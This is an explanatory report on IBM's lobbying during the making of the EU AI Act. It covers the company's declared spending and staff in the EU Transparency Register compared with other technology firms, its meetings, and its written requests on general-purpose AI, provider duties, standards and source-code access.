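# IBM's lobbying on the EU AI Act and its declared spending in the EU Transparency Register

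## Background: the AI Act, the lobby register and IBM's interest in both

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it has been in force since August 2024. IBM, the American technology company, lobbied the EU institutions while they negotiated it. The company mainly asked them to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself, a position it calls "precision regulation". IBM declares its lobbying costs in the EU Transparency Register, the public database of organisations that lobby the EU institutions. For 2020, the last full year before the proposal, it declared between €1.75 million and €2 million.

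IBM's requests on the AI Act are public, but only IBM could say how much it spent lobbying on the law. The register shows roughly what a company spends each year on all its EU lobbying, with no breakdown by law. LobbyFacts' *IBM Corporation (IBM)*, an archived copy of the company's entry from 2021, lists twenty EU initiatives that IBM followed, among them the Digital Services Act, a digital services tax and eco-design rules for servers. Only one of the twenty, a Commission policy paper from 2018, has artificial intelligence in its title. IBM described the list as non-exhaustive, so the absence of the AI Act proves little.

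### How the Act was made, and whom a company could lobby

The Commission announced a European initiative on AI in April 2018 and set up a High-Level Expert Group that June. The group published ethics guidelines in April 2019 and policy recommendations two months later. In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper with five options for regulation. This chronology comes from *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a critical study for Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy. Up to this point, only the Commission was drafting the law. A company with an interest in it could meet Commissioners, their private offices (called cabinets) or the department writing the text, answer public consultations, or sit on the expert group.

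The Commission presented its draft on 21 April 2021. The text then passed to the European Parliament and the Council, where member state governments negotiate, and each prepared its own version. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022 (Pingen, 2023, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*), and the Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline.

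During these two years, lobbyists had to work on the Parliament and the Council at the same time. In the Parliament, the obvious people to see were the two rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who steered the bill, and the shadow rapporteurs, who followed it for the other political groups, though one parliamentary assistant told Schyns that lobbyists do better to meet assistants and political advisers because they do the drafting. In the Council, the targets were national ministries, their diplomats in Brussels and the country holding the rotating presidency, which chaired the talks.

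Representatives of the Parliament, the Council and the Commission then met in trilogues, the closed negotiations that produce the final text of an EU law. A company could still approach any of the three sides, but it needed contacts who would tell it what was being negotiated. The Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on the night of 8 to 9 December 2023, after more than 37 hours of talks, according to Agence Europe. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

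Public evidence of lobbying is most plentiful for the period before the draft existed and scarcest for the talks in which the governments and the trilogue negotiators settled the wording. The Commission publishes its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists. In the Parliament, as Schyns notes, only rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs had to report theirs at the time, and their assistants did not. Council diplomats had no such duty, and many member states keep no register that would fill the gap.

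Companies also had reason to lobby after the vote. Harmonised standards contain much of the practical detail, and a product that follows one is presumed to meet the law. Private firms have a large presence in the bodies that write those standards. Legislators have also already amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

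### Four levels of risk, and a model that fits none of them

The Act follows a risk-based approach. Risk here means the probability of harm combined with its severity, as the German regulator explains in Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels*, and duties become stricter as risk rises. The Council of the EU presents the scheme as a pyramid of four levels:

- Unacceptable risk: the Act bans the practice. Social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour and treats them worse for it, is an example.
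- High risk: the system may go on the market, under strict duties. Software that screens job applicants belongs here.
- Limited risk: people must know what they are dealing with. A chatbot has to make clear that it is a machine.
- Minimal risk: the Act adds no rules. Spam filters are the usual example.

"Limited risk" is a common explanatory term but not a category in the Act's text, as Kosinski, Scapicchio and Robertson (2024) point out in *What is the Artificial Intelligence Act of the European Union*, an explainer on IBM's website. Most of the Act concerns high-risk systems. The provider, which develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market, must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment before sale. The deployer, which uses the system in its work, has lighter duties, such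 as following the instructions and keeping logs. These rules will apply to hiring software and most other stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027.

Every example in the pyramid is a use, but a large language model has no single use until somebody gives it one. The same model could sort spam for one customer and job applications for another. If the duties depend on purpose, the company that trained the model cannot tell which duties it should meet. Microsoft made this argument in a 2022 letter to the Czech presidency of the Council, writing that there was no way to comply with the high-risk requirements without knowing the purpose of a general-purpose tool.

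Bias in the training data, however, enters a general-purpose model before any customer uses it, and a small firm that builds on the model can do little to find or remove it. Schyns therefore argues that freeing the makers of such models from responsibility leaves a large hole in the regulation. A risk assessment needs both the customer's knowledge of the purpose and the supplier's knowledge of the model. The Commission at first saw no need to define general-purpose AI, arguing that the law covered only high-risk use. The final Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, by Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, analyses that chapter duty by duty.

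### What the Transparency Register records

The Parliament and the Commission have run a joint register since 2011. The *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (2021), in the Official Journal of the European Union, gave the register its present form and brought in the Council. It took effect on 1 July 2021, ten weeks after the Commission proposed the AI Act. Its legal basis is Article 295 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the three institutions conclude binding agreements with one another. Such an agreement binds the institutions but not the lobbyists, so registration is voluntary in law, but the institutions promise to refuse certain kinds of access to anyone who has not registered, which they call "conditionality".

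In practice, a company that lobbies in Brussels on any scale has to register. Navarro, Krušinskaitė and Thiel (2025), writing on behalf of the register's secretariat in *Transparency in European Public Affairs*, list the current rules. Commissioners, their cabinets and Commission managers may meet only registered lobbyists. The same rule applies to the Council's Secretary-General and directors-general. The Parliament requires registration for access passes and for speaking at its hearings, but only recommends that its members limit their meetings to registered lobbyists.

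Some of these conditions are newer than the AI Act. According to LobbyFacts, the Commission published only the meetings of Commissioners, cabinet members and directors-general until the end of 2024, and added those of other managers in January 2025. The published record would therefore not include meetings with the heads of unit who worked on the draft law in 2021.

A company that lobbies for itself, as IBM does, has to declare four main things.

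The company picks one of 33 bands for its yearly lobbying spending. Under the Transparency Register's *Guidelines*, it adds up the pay of its lobbyists, a share of office costs, campaigns and events, travel, consultants' fees and part of its subscriptions to trade associations. If an association spends 60% of its time on lobbying, a member counts 60% of its membership fee. The total covers the last closed financial year, so an entry never includes current spending. Between €1 million and €3 million, each band is €250,000 wide. Spending can therefore grow by almost that much without changing the entry, or move into the next band after a rise of a few euros.

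The company states how many people lobby for it and what share of their time they spend on it, and the register converts these figures into full-time equivalents. Three employees who lobby for 40, 20 and 10 hours a week count as 1.75 full-time equivalents, based on a 40-hour week.

The company lists the EU laws and policies it tries to influence, by title where possible, but does not report how much money or staff time it spends on each.

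The company lists the associations and networks it belongs to. Work that a company does exclusively on behalf of an association counts as the association's activity, so part of a company's lobbying can appear in that association's entry.

These entries are based on a broad definition of lobbying, which includes meetings, position papers, commissioned research and open letters but excludes replies to an institution's direct request for facts or expertise.

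Registrants supply all of this themselves. The secretariat checked 4,441 existing registrations in 2024. It can remove an entry and bar the organisation from returning for up to two years, but it cannot impose a fine. *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), a report by the German watchdog LobbyControl written with Corporate Europe Observatory, covers the results of the two groups' complaints about suspicious figures. Nine corporate lobbies had substantially under-reported and had to correct their entries. The upward corrections came to €2.45 million, while reductions and deleted entries came to more than €45 million. Errors run in both directions, so a declared figure is best read as a company's own estimate.

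### IBM between supplier and customer

IBM sells AI mainly to other businesses. In its 2021 submission to the Commission on the draft Act, IBM said that many of its products are general-purpose tools and programming interfaces that customers use to develop and train AI systems on their own data. It gave the example of Watson Studio, a workspace for data scientists that supplies building blocks for AI systems. IBM has since added its own family of general-purpose models, Granite, and it sells consulting and software for building AI agents.

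A bank might train one of these tools to score loan applicants, a use that the Act classes as high-risk. The system's provider must run the risk management, write the documentation and pass the conformity assessment. If the bank counts as the provider, it does this with some help from IBM. If IBM counts as the provider because it made the underlying tool, it must meet these duties for a system it did not design, trained on data it may never have seen, and repeat the work for every customer with a high-risk use. Fines for breaching the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with IBM's business model, how the law divides duties between supplier and customer may matter more than how many duties it imposes.

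Not all customers share this interest. In 2022 an industry association was collecting signatures against rules for general-purpose AI, and the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, advised its members not to sign. Schyns explains that if the makers of the models are exempt, the small firms that build on them must do the compliance work.

IBM also stood to gain from regulation. Watson Studio already included tools for managing the robustness and fairness of AI models, and Kosinski and colleagues write on IBM's website that the Act may raise demand for software that handles documentation, governance and audits. A law that placed firm duties on businesses that deploy AI could bring IBM customers. This is an inference from what IBM sells and does not establish why it took its positions, but it is consistent with IBM's welcoming the Act in principle and objecting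 to parts of it. IBM also provides a general-purpose model, Granite, and so falls under the Act's rules for such models.

### IBM's seat on the expert group

IBM's involvement began well before the Act was drafted. The High-Level Expert Group that the Commission set up in June 2018 had 52 members, nearly half representing businesses, including IBM and Google. The group drew up seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and the first draft of the Act relied heavily on its advice.

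Schyns calls the group "dominated by industry representatives". On seat count alone, this is an overstatement, since business members did not hold a majority. Her case is stronger if it includes the nine academics and civil society members with funding ties to large technology companies, who together with the business members made up more than half of the group. The Commission did not consider these ties serious enough to exclude anyone, and two of these academics, Andrea Renda and Luciano Floridi, have said they saw no conflict of interest.

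Thomas Metzinger, a professor of ethics and a member of the group, was more critical. He said that "red lines", uses of AI that the group would have declared non-negotiable, had disappeared from the text, and he called the result "ethics-washing". None of this criticism is specific to IBM. The only specific account of a company trying to insert its own wording concerns Google, whose representative reportedly proposed copying a phrase from Google's ethics guidelines into the recommendations.

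IBM cited its work on the group as evidence of its commitment to responsible AI. In the same 2021 submission, it commended the Commission for following the group's key recommendations, which IBM had helped to make, when drafting the requirements for high-risk systems.

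## What the register shows: money, staff and meetings

IBM has been in the Transparency Register since January 2009, under the number 7721359944-96. LobbyFacts, a database run by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, has an archived copy of IBM's entry up to 19 September 2021, five months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. The copy stops there because the register changed format the next day and no longer supplied complete daily data. For the 2020 financial year, IBM declared costs of €1,750,000 to €1,999,999. It had ten lobbyists, or 6.75 full-time equivalents (FTE), and four of them held passes to the European Parliament. The copy also lists 124 meetings with the Commission.

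No dated cost band for IBM has been found for any financial year from 2021 to 2025, a period that includes all of the Parliament and Council's negotiations on the Act. The official register does not keep past declarations the way LobbyFacts does, and the watchdogs' reports mostly name the largest spenders and list other companies in separate data sheets.

IBM's website puts its EU lobbying spending at "between EUR 1.75–2 million" in its "most recent filing". The page has no date and does not name the year of the filing, so this may be the 2020 figure again. LobbyControl's *Lobbying power of Amazon, Google and Co. continues to grow*, which uses register data from August 2023, gives IBM 7.25 full-time equivalent staff. Most of those data refer to 2022, though some are a year or two older.

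On these figures, IBM added the equivalent of one half-time lobbyist between 2020 and about 2022, while Amazon went from 5 to 8 full-time equivalents over roughly the same period. IBM may have moved people from other subjects to the AI Act, which the register would not show, but it did not expand its Brussels team for the negotiations the way some competitors did.

### IBM among its peers

*The Lobby Network* (Bank, Duffy et al., 2021), a study for the two watchdogs, counted 612 companies and associations that lobbied the EU on digital policy and together spent at least €97 million a year. Google spent the most of any company, at €5.75 million. IBM shared seventh place with Intel, Qualcomm and Vodafone, at €1.75 million each. Three-quarters of the companies spent less than €200,000 each, and IBM spent almost nine times that amount.

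The study used the lower end of each cost band. On that basis IBM accounted for about 1.8% of the sector's spending. Its 2020 band divided by 6.75 FTE gives about €259,000 to €296,000 for each full-time lobbyist. This is not a salary, since the declared total covers more than pay. The same division for other companies, again with the lower end of the band, gives very different results:

| Company | Declared costs, 2021 study | Lobbyists (FTE), 2021 | Costs per FTE | Lobbyists (FTE), 2023 |
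|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | €5.75 million | 5 | €1,150,000 | 8.7 |
| Facebook (Meta) | €5.5 million | 14 | €393,000 | 17.05 |
| Microsoft | €5.25 million | 7.5 | €700,000 | not given |
| Apple | €3.5 million | 4.5 | €778,000 | 7.5 |
| Huawei | €3 million | 19 | €158,000 | 11 |
| Amazon | €2.75 million | 5 | €550,000 | 8 |
| IBM | €1.75 million | 6.75 | €259,000 | 7.25 |

The costs and most of the 2021 staff figures come from Bank and colleagues. IBM's 2021 staff figure comes from LobbyFacts. Apple's 2021 staff figure and the 2023 column come from LobbyControl, which gives Google 5.5 FTE for 2021 instead of 5.

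In 2021, IBM had more in-house lobbyists than Google or Amazon but a far smaller declared lobbying budget. Google probably bought more outside help. Bank and colleagues describe how the largest technology companies pay consultancies, law firms, lobby groups and think tanks as well as their own staff. A single yearly total is not enough to confirm this for any one company, but IBM's ratio of lobbyists to spending suggests that it spent most of its declared budget on its own staff.

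In 2023 the watchdogs counted 651 organisations in the sector spending €113 million on lobbying, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow*. By October 2025 spending had reached €151 million, 55.6% more than in 2021, as Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) reports. IBM was no longer among the ten biggest spenders, which Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, lists as Meta, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Qualcomm, Google, Digital Europe, Telefónica, Intel and Samsung.

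IBM could have dropped out of the top ten even if it had spent the same amount on lobbying every year. The 2021 ranking covered only companies, while the later one includes Digital Europe, a trade association. Other companies also began to declare more than IBM had. Telefónica and Deutsche Telekom entered the top ten in 2023 with €2 million each, just above IBM's 2020 band. Qualcomm, which had declared the same €1.75 million as IBM in the 2021 study, was at €4.5 million by May 2026, according to LobbyControl.

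### How far to trust the declarations

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl describe the register as "riddled with inaccurate data" in *The EU's lobby league table* (2025). They examined 175 entries with declared spending of €1 million or more and judged at least 12 of them implausibly high. In 2026 they excluded 16 of 189 entries for the same reason. They want a legally binding register, which they told Euronews (2025) was the only way to impose meaningful sanctions for inaccurate data.

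The register's secretariat investigated their 2025 complaint and confirmed part of the charge. Nestlé raised its declared spending by €850,000, and Yara, a fertiliser company, raised its by €600,000. Together these made up more than half of the upward corrections, though the downward corrections were far larger.

IBM is not among the 12 suspected over-reporters that the watchdogs named in 2025. Their reasons for doubting other companies provide two rough checks on IBM's entry. The first is whether spending looks too low for the number of lobbyists. Leonardo, an Italian arms manufacturer, declared seven full-time lobbyists on less than €400,000, or at most €57,000 each. IBM declared about five times as much per lobbyist. The second is whether a company declares large sums but has no visible presence in Brussels. None of the 16 registrants whose entries were removed in 2026 had a Brussels office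 or a Parliament pass, and most had held few or no high-level meetings with the Commission. IBM had an office on Rue Montoyer, four passes and more than a hundred meetings.

LobbyFacts warns that the costs and staff numbers in IBM's entry are "extraordinarily high" and may be over-declared. These warnings deserve little weight, because IBM's costs were less than a third of Google's and the watchdogs that run LobbyFacts used IBM's figure in their own ranking. The declaration looks plausible, although only IBM's accounts could verify it.

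### Why there is no figure for the AI Act

Even an accurate total would not show what IBM spent on the AI Act, because the total covers about twenty EU initiatives. An equal division would give roughly €87,500 to €100,000 for each, but there is no reason to think IBM divided its effort equally. It would assign the same amount to the General Data Protection Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2016, as to the Digital Services Act, which the Commission proposed only in December 2020. The list of initiatives also includes broad headings such as "EU Trade Strategy", which could occupy one lobbyist for a week or several for a year.

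The 2020 financial year also ended almost four months before the Commission published its draft of the Act, so any money IBM spent on AI policy that year would have gone on the earlier stage, when the Commission was consulting on its White Paper. IBM declared that all its EU lobbying in 2020 cost under €2 million, which sets an upper limit on its AI spending at that stage. The cost bands for the period of the negotiations are missing, so no upper limit can be tied to those years.

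The rise in the whole sector's lobbying spending between 2021 and 2023 doesn't show how much went towards the AI Act either. LobbyControl links that rise to the large number of digital laws then under discussion, including the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act as well as the AI Act. IBM's entry names the first two.

### Meetings with the Commission and the Parliament

The archived entry gives a total of 124 meetings between IBM and senior Commission officials, but not the date, subject or official for each. The total covers meetings on all subjects from 2014, when the published records begin, to September 2021, which is fewer than 20 a year. Most of that period came before the draft Act. Some of the meetings may well have been about artificial intelligence, but no dated meeting on the subject between IBM and a Commissioner, a senior official or an MEP has been found.

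More is known about other companies. Schyns obtained Commission documents through freedom of information requests, including minutes of a meeting on 9 July 2021 between Microsoft and Roberto Viola of DG CNECT, the department that oversaw the drafting. According to the minutes, they discussed the American and European positions on the draft and its possible effect on start-ups. Minutes from October 2021 show that Facebook told the cabinet of Commissioner Thierry Breton it was in touch with member states and MEPs about the Act. Similar records for IBM would make it possible to compare what the company asked for in private with what it published.

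Schyns found 1,012 recorded lobby meetings on AI in the Parliament by mid-January 2023, with 551 different lobbyists. Google had the most, with 28, followed by the European consumer organisation BEUC with 18, Microsoft with 14 and Siemens with 12. IBM is not in the published top ten, where the last four organisations had nine meetings each, so it had at most nine recorded meetings. The average was fewer than two per lobbyist, so IBM could have been well outside the top ten and still had more meetings than the average lobbyist.

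Schyns started from 35,287 recorded meetings of all kinds and counted those whose title or related file mentioned artificial intelligence, or which concerned the Parliament's special committee on AI. Her count would therefore leave out a meeting listed under "digital policy", even if it was mostly about the AI Act, and include a meeting about AI in general, even if nobody discussed the draft. This matters for a company like IBM, which lobbied on many digital laws at once.

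MEPs' reporting was also patchy. Some of the few who had to disclose their meetings did so only after Schyns contacted them. Two shadow rapporteurs from the Identity and Democracy group, Jean-Lin Lacapelle and Jaak Madison, still reported none. The count ends five months before the Parliament adopted its position and almost eleven months before the provisional deal, so it leaves out the period when rules for foundation models became a central dispute.

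In January 2025, five months after the AI Act came into force, the Commission began disclosing meetings for a wider group of officials, now about 1,500. The change makes it easier to follow lobbying on amendments and on how the Commission applies the Act, but not on the original draft.

### National capitals and trade associations

The EU register also leaves out lobbying of national governments, but IBM appears in some countries' own registers. On Lobbying.ie, the Irish register, IBM reports that its executives met the ministers Smyth, at an event in Poland, and Coveney, in New York and Dublin. IBM does not connect these meetings to the AI Act in its return, but they show that it had direct access to members of a government that votes in the Council.

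Germany's register gives narrower ranges than the EU's. According to the Bundestag's *IBM Deutschland GmbH* (2024), IBM's German subsidiary spent between €1,350,001 and €1,360,000 on lobbying the German parliament and federal government in 2022, when Germany was helping to settle the Council's position on the Act. The sum is more than three-quarters of the lower end of IBM's 2020 range for EU lobbying. Like the EU figure, it covers all subjects, from cybersecurity and defence to labour law.

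The declared sum fell to between €810,001 and €820,000 for 2023 (Bundestag, *IBM Deutschland GmbH*, 2025). Part of the drop may come from a change in counting, because the earlier entry gives a headcount of 31 to 40 employees and the later one gives 3.02 full-time equivalents. The 2023 figures work out at about €268,000 to €272,000 per full-time equivalent lobbyist, within the range for Brussels in 2020. Declared spending then rose to at least €980,001 for 2024 (Bundestag, 2025) and at least €1,010,001 for 2025 (Bundestag, 2026).

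IBM also spent less than its large competitors on lobbying in Berlin. heise online's *Lobbying* reports 2023 spending of €1.7 million for Google, €1.66 million for Microsoft, €1.44 million for SAP, €1.23 million for Amazon and just over €1 million for Meta. Google's German budget was about twice IBM's, a smaller gap than in Brussels in 2020, when Google's budget was more than three times IBM's.

The German entry from March 2025 also names the AI Act, listing its practical implementation in Germany as the first of nine legislative projects. IBM sent members of the Bundestag a three-page paper on that project on 14 March 2025. This is firm evidence of lobbying on the Act, but it dates from after the law was in force. The German register does not divide costs by project either.

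IBM also lobbies through trade associations, which is hard to see in the register. Its German subsidiary listed 12 memberships in the entry with its 2022 figures and 18 in the one from March 2025, including Bitkom, the main German digital association, and the American Chamber of Commerce in Germany. When an association meets an official or an MEP on behalf of its members, the meeting normally appears under the association's name. Trade associations held 174 of the 1,012 AI meetings that Schyns counted in the Parliament, and the published totals do not show which members' views they presented.

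## What IBM asked for in writing

IBM's case on the AI Act starts from the premise that AI does harm through how it is used. A language model on a server hurts nobody until someone uses it to turn down job applicants or refuse loans. The company that chooses this use knows whom the decisions affect, how much its staff rely on the output and how much harm a mistake would do. A supplier with thousands of customers usually knows none of this. If the law places its duties on the company that chooses the use, the party best able to judge the risk has to manage it, and customers with harmless uses bear no extra cost.

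IBM held this view before there was a draft law. *IBM calls for precision regulation on AI* (Hagemann and Leclerc, 2020) set it out on 21 January 2020, a month before the Commission's White Paper. It was written for the IBM Policy Lab, the company's policy forum. Jean-Marc Leclerc also led IBM's EU affairs team, so he was responsible for its lobbying in Brussels too. A related IBM post, *"Precision Regulation" and Facial Recognition*, described the approach as carefully targeting policy at legitimate concerns while promoting innovation. Hardly anyone would disagree with that aim, but how the law should divide duties between companies is contested.

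In the 2020 paper, which IBM (2023) also issued as a PDF, Hagemann and Leclerc divide companies into "providers", which supply research, tools and programming interfaces, and "owners", which train, control or operate the models in commercial use. The Act uses "provider" differently, so a firm that trains a hiring system on its own data and sells it is an owner in IBM's scheme but a provider under the Act.

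Hagemann and Leclerc wanted both providers and owners to appoint a lead AI ethics official, assess each system's potential for harm and test for bias before and after sale, with detailed, auditable records for high-risk uses. On bias testing, they preferred agreed standards to new AI-specific rules, and they suggested that governments limit the liability of companies that certify to such standards. Their disclosure proposal did not cover source code. IBM's later requests on standards and source code therefore grew out of positions it held before the Commission's draft existed.

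### The 2021 submission

In its five-page submission to the Commission, IBM applied this position to individual articles of the draft. It supported much of the text, including the risk-based approach, all the bans in Article 5, and the duty in Article 52 to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, such as a chatbot. IBM added that it opposed facial recognition for mass surveillance and racial profiling. Opposing these uses probably had little effect on its business, since it had already stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition.

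IBM's first request was that the definition of an AI system exclude "building block" tools, which customers use to make their own AI systems. It gave Watson Studio as its example. IBM argued that such a tool only helps the customer develop a system, and that the customer's system is the one with a specific purpose. It presented the exclusion as a clarification, and read Recital 60, part of the draft's explanatory preamble, as a sign that the Commission did not mean to cover tools and models that are not themselves AI systems.

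IBM also thought the definition covered ordinary software. A GPS system, for example, can produce outputs that influence its surroundings without using AI. IBM proposed limiting the definition to software whose outputs "cannot be fully predicted by the natural person developing the system".

This request fits poorly with IBM's argument that risk depends on how a technology is used, not on the technology itself. A program that rejects job applicants by fixed rules is predictable to its developer, but it can be as unfair to them as a trained model. By IBM's own argument, how the software reaches its decision should not matter. IBM could reply that predictable software is easier to check and that discrimination law already covers it, but that would be an argument about the technology rather than its use.

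The request on employment follows more directly from IBM's principle. The draft's Annex III listed hiring and staff management among the high-risk uses. IBM objected that this treated every human resources application alike, whatever its risk to fundamental rights, and would discourage tools that benefit workers as well as employers. It asked the Commission to distinguish between applications by use case but did not name any that should come off the list.

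IBM considered two of the duties for high-risk systems impossible to meet. Article 10 required training data to be "free of errors", and Article 14 required human oversight that would let users "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations. IBM said that a developer cannot guarantee what a user will understand. For training data, it proposed that developers vet their data sets for errors and completeness "in accordance with industry standards".

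IBM had a strong point, because hardly any large data set is free of errors. But under its wording, an authority would have checked whether the developer had followed the usual procedure, so a data set could have passed with serious errors still in it. The level of protection would have depended on the standards.

#### Who counts as the provider

IBM was particularly concerned about Article 28, which determined when a company other than the original maker takes on a provider's duties. It asked for the article to be changed so that a customer that trains or modifies an existing system in a way that makes it high-risk would count as its provider, while suppliers of software, tools, components, pre-trained models, data or network services would not count as providers.

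IBM gave practical reasons, noting that one company may develop a whole system or a systems integrator may assemble it from several vendors' tools. The customer may collect its own training data or buy it. Some systems change a great deal with new data and others hardly at all, so either the original developer or a later user may be the right party to test for bias. IBM thereby conceded that the supplier sometimes has to do the testing, but the exemption it drafted for suppliers made no allowance for such cases.

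IBM accepted that suppliers need to help their customers comply, and cited Recital 60. But a recital guides how a law is read and does not create a duty by itself. IBM proposed writing the suppliers' exemption into a binding article, but not a requirement that they cooperate. Under its amendments, a customer whose supplier refused to help would have had to rely on their contract.

#### Standards, source code and time

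The draft let the Commission adopt "common specifications", technical rules that it writes itself. IBM wanted the Commission to use this power only after requesting a harmonised standard and finding the result insufficient. The standards bodies, and the private firms active in them, would then always have the first chance to write the rules.

IBM asked the Commission to delete the power of market surveillance authorities to request a system's source code. It argued that disclosure could put trade secrets at risk and went against established practice in international digital trade, and that the authorities did not need the code. Businesses often raise the concern about trade secrets, and confidentiality rules can partly address it. IBM gave no support for its claim that the authorities did not need the code, which they may well want to examine if they suspect a fault in the software.

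At the end of the submission, IBM argued that 24 months was too short to hire and train staff at the bodies that assess high-risk systems and to have harmonised standards ready, and pointed to the EU's experience with medical devices. It also complained that the draft provided for a separate authority in each member state with no single point of contact, which it considered at odds with a harmonised law.

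### From developer tools to large models

When IBM wrote about "general-purpose tools" in 2021, it mainly meant developer software such as Watson Studio. IBM's division of duties works fairly well for such software, because a customer that trains a system on its own data can check that data for bias. But IBM's proposed exemption also covered pre-trained models, which a supplier trains before the customer sees them.

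In 2023 IBM extended the argument to foundation models in a guide for policymakers by Francesca Rossi, Joshua New and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. In their summary of the guide, IBM's *What policymakers need to know about foundation models*, they acknowledge that these models can amplify existing risks, such as bias, and bring new ones, such as hallucination, in which a model produces false but plausible content. They still recommend a risk-based framework "appropriately focused on the deployers of AI systems".

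The guide makes four recommendations: promote transparency, use flexible approaches, differentiate between business models, and study emerging risks carefully. IBM sells models mainly to other businesses, so the third recommendation could matter a great deal to the company if legislators took it to mean lighter rules for such suppliers than for operators of public chatbots. The fourth would put off a decision, because policymakers have no reason yet to legislate on a risk they are still studying.

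IBM also defended open-source AI, where developers publish a model for others to use and change. In the week of the provisional deal on the Act, Chris Padilla, its head of government affairs, told Fortune (2023) that raising fears about open-source innovation was "a classic regulatory capture approach", and accused Microsoft of taking it. He was speaking about the wider debate over AI regulation, but his remark shows that IBM and Microsoft disagreed about open models, though both opposed heavy duties on general-purpose tools.

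#### What a deployer cannot repair

The main objection to IBM's position is that a deployer, often a small firm, cannot inspect or repair a model it has bought. If the model is biased, the deployer can add filters, restrict its use or look for another supplier, but none of these fixes the model.

A group led by Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argued in a policy brief that general-purpose AI poses serious risks and that the Act must not exempt it. They wanted the rules to cover a model's whole life cycle and to apply to its original developers. According to the Mozilla Foundation, 57 institutions and individuals signed in support. In a separate brief, *How the EU Can Take on General Purpose AI in the AI Act*, Mozilla called the Commission's first draft a major loophole for some of the world's most powerful technology companies. It proposed dividing responsibilities between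 developers of general-purpose AI and those who adapt and use it, with special provision for open source.

Industry's fullest reply is the *Open letter on the proposed regulation of artificial intelligence* (2022) from the Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic. The arguments are the confederation's own, but they are close to IBM's. The confederation argued that a general-purpose tool may have hundreds or thousands of applications, so its maker cannot foresee every risk. It wanted the law to place direct duties on deployers, who could then require help from their suppliers by contract, as is common in manufacturing, and suppliers would have a commercial interest in helping. It accepted that the law could encourage cooperation more strongly, but opposed making cooperation a general obligation. It suggested one exception, modelled on the EU's data protection law, under which a deployer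 could demand a written agreement from a developer that had agreed to supply a system for a high-risk use.

This works for a bank that can negotiate with its suppliers, but much less well for a ten-person firm that accepts a large supplier's standard terms. The supplier can exclude high-risk uses or offer little help with them.

IBM's answer was that suppliers should cooperate and share information. That would help a deployer avoid an unsuitable model or use a flawed one more carefully, but it would not remove the flaw. Open models help somewhat more, since a customer with the necessary skill can test and retrain them. IBM is convincing on the risks that arise from a particular use, but its critics have the better case on faults that come with the model, because only the supplier can correct them at the source.

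### The letters from trade associations

Trade associations made similar demands in joint letters. All the signatories were associations, so IBM signed none of these letters in its own name.

In the first, on 27 September 2022, ten associations led by BSA, a software industry association, urged the Council and the Parliament to reject amendments they were considering that would bring general-purpose AI into the Act (BSA, 2022). The associations argued that this would overturn the risk-based approach, place "virtually impossible" and retroactive duties on low-risk AI, harm open-source development and slow the uptake of AI in Europe. They wanted general-purpose AI left out of the law's scope, which went further than asking for duties to be divided differently.

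A year later, excluding general-purpose systems was no longer realistic, because both the Parliament and the Council had included them in their positions. In the *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023), dated 29 September, 15 associations asked instead that the rules cover general-purpose systems and foundation models only when someone uses them for high-risk applications. CCIA Europe, which represents computer and communications companies and led the effort, wanted no rules on "the underlying technology as such". The associations also asked that developers be free to forbid high-risk uses or limit their liability for what third parties do. This would let a developer sell a general-purpose model and leave the legal risk of a high-risk use with the customer.

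At least three of the 15 signatories have a documented connection with IBM. Two are BSA and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU. In the author note to the precision regulation paper, IBM describes Leclerc as chair of BSA's policy committee for Europe, the Middle East and Africa and as a vice-chair of the chamber's digital economy committee, without dating either post. The third is eco, the German internet industry association, which IBM's German subsidiary lists among its 15 memberships in its Bundestag entry of July 2026, almost three years after the letter. Bitkom, another of IBM's memberships, did not sign.

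An IBM employee who chairs a committee can influence an association's position, but other members also have to accept it. Some of the associations' demands do not appear in IBM's submission. For example, the 15 associations warned against unintentionally banning biometric categorisation, while IBM had supported the bans in the 2021 draft without reservation. IBM's own papers are therefore a better guide to its position than the associations' letter, which is evidence of what organised industry wanted.

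Some of the associations later moved towards their critics on information sharing. On 27 November 2023, eleven days before the final night of negotiations, six associations, including BSA, eco and three other signatories of the September letter, published a *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023). They asked for a formal mechanism for makers of foundation models to share information on capabilities and limitations with deployers. A year earlier, the Czech confederation had wanted to leave most such sharing to the market. The six associations still opposed special rules for "highly capable" or "high impact" models, arguing that the proposed criteria had no clear link to the risk of any system built with such models. They also opposed new copyright requirements for training data.

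### IBM's requests since the vote

On 13 March 2024, the day the Parliament voted for the final text, IBM (2024) applauded the decision in a press release. Montgomery praised the EU for "comprehensive, smart AI legislation" and said the Act's risk-based approach matched IBM's practices. She also offered customers help with compliance and mentioned IBM's watsonx.governance product. Because the press release was partly an advertisement, it is weaker evidence that IBM got what it had asked for.

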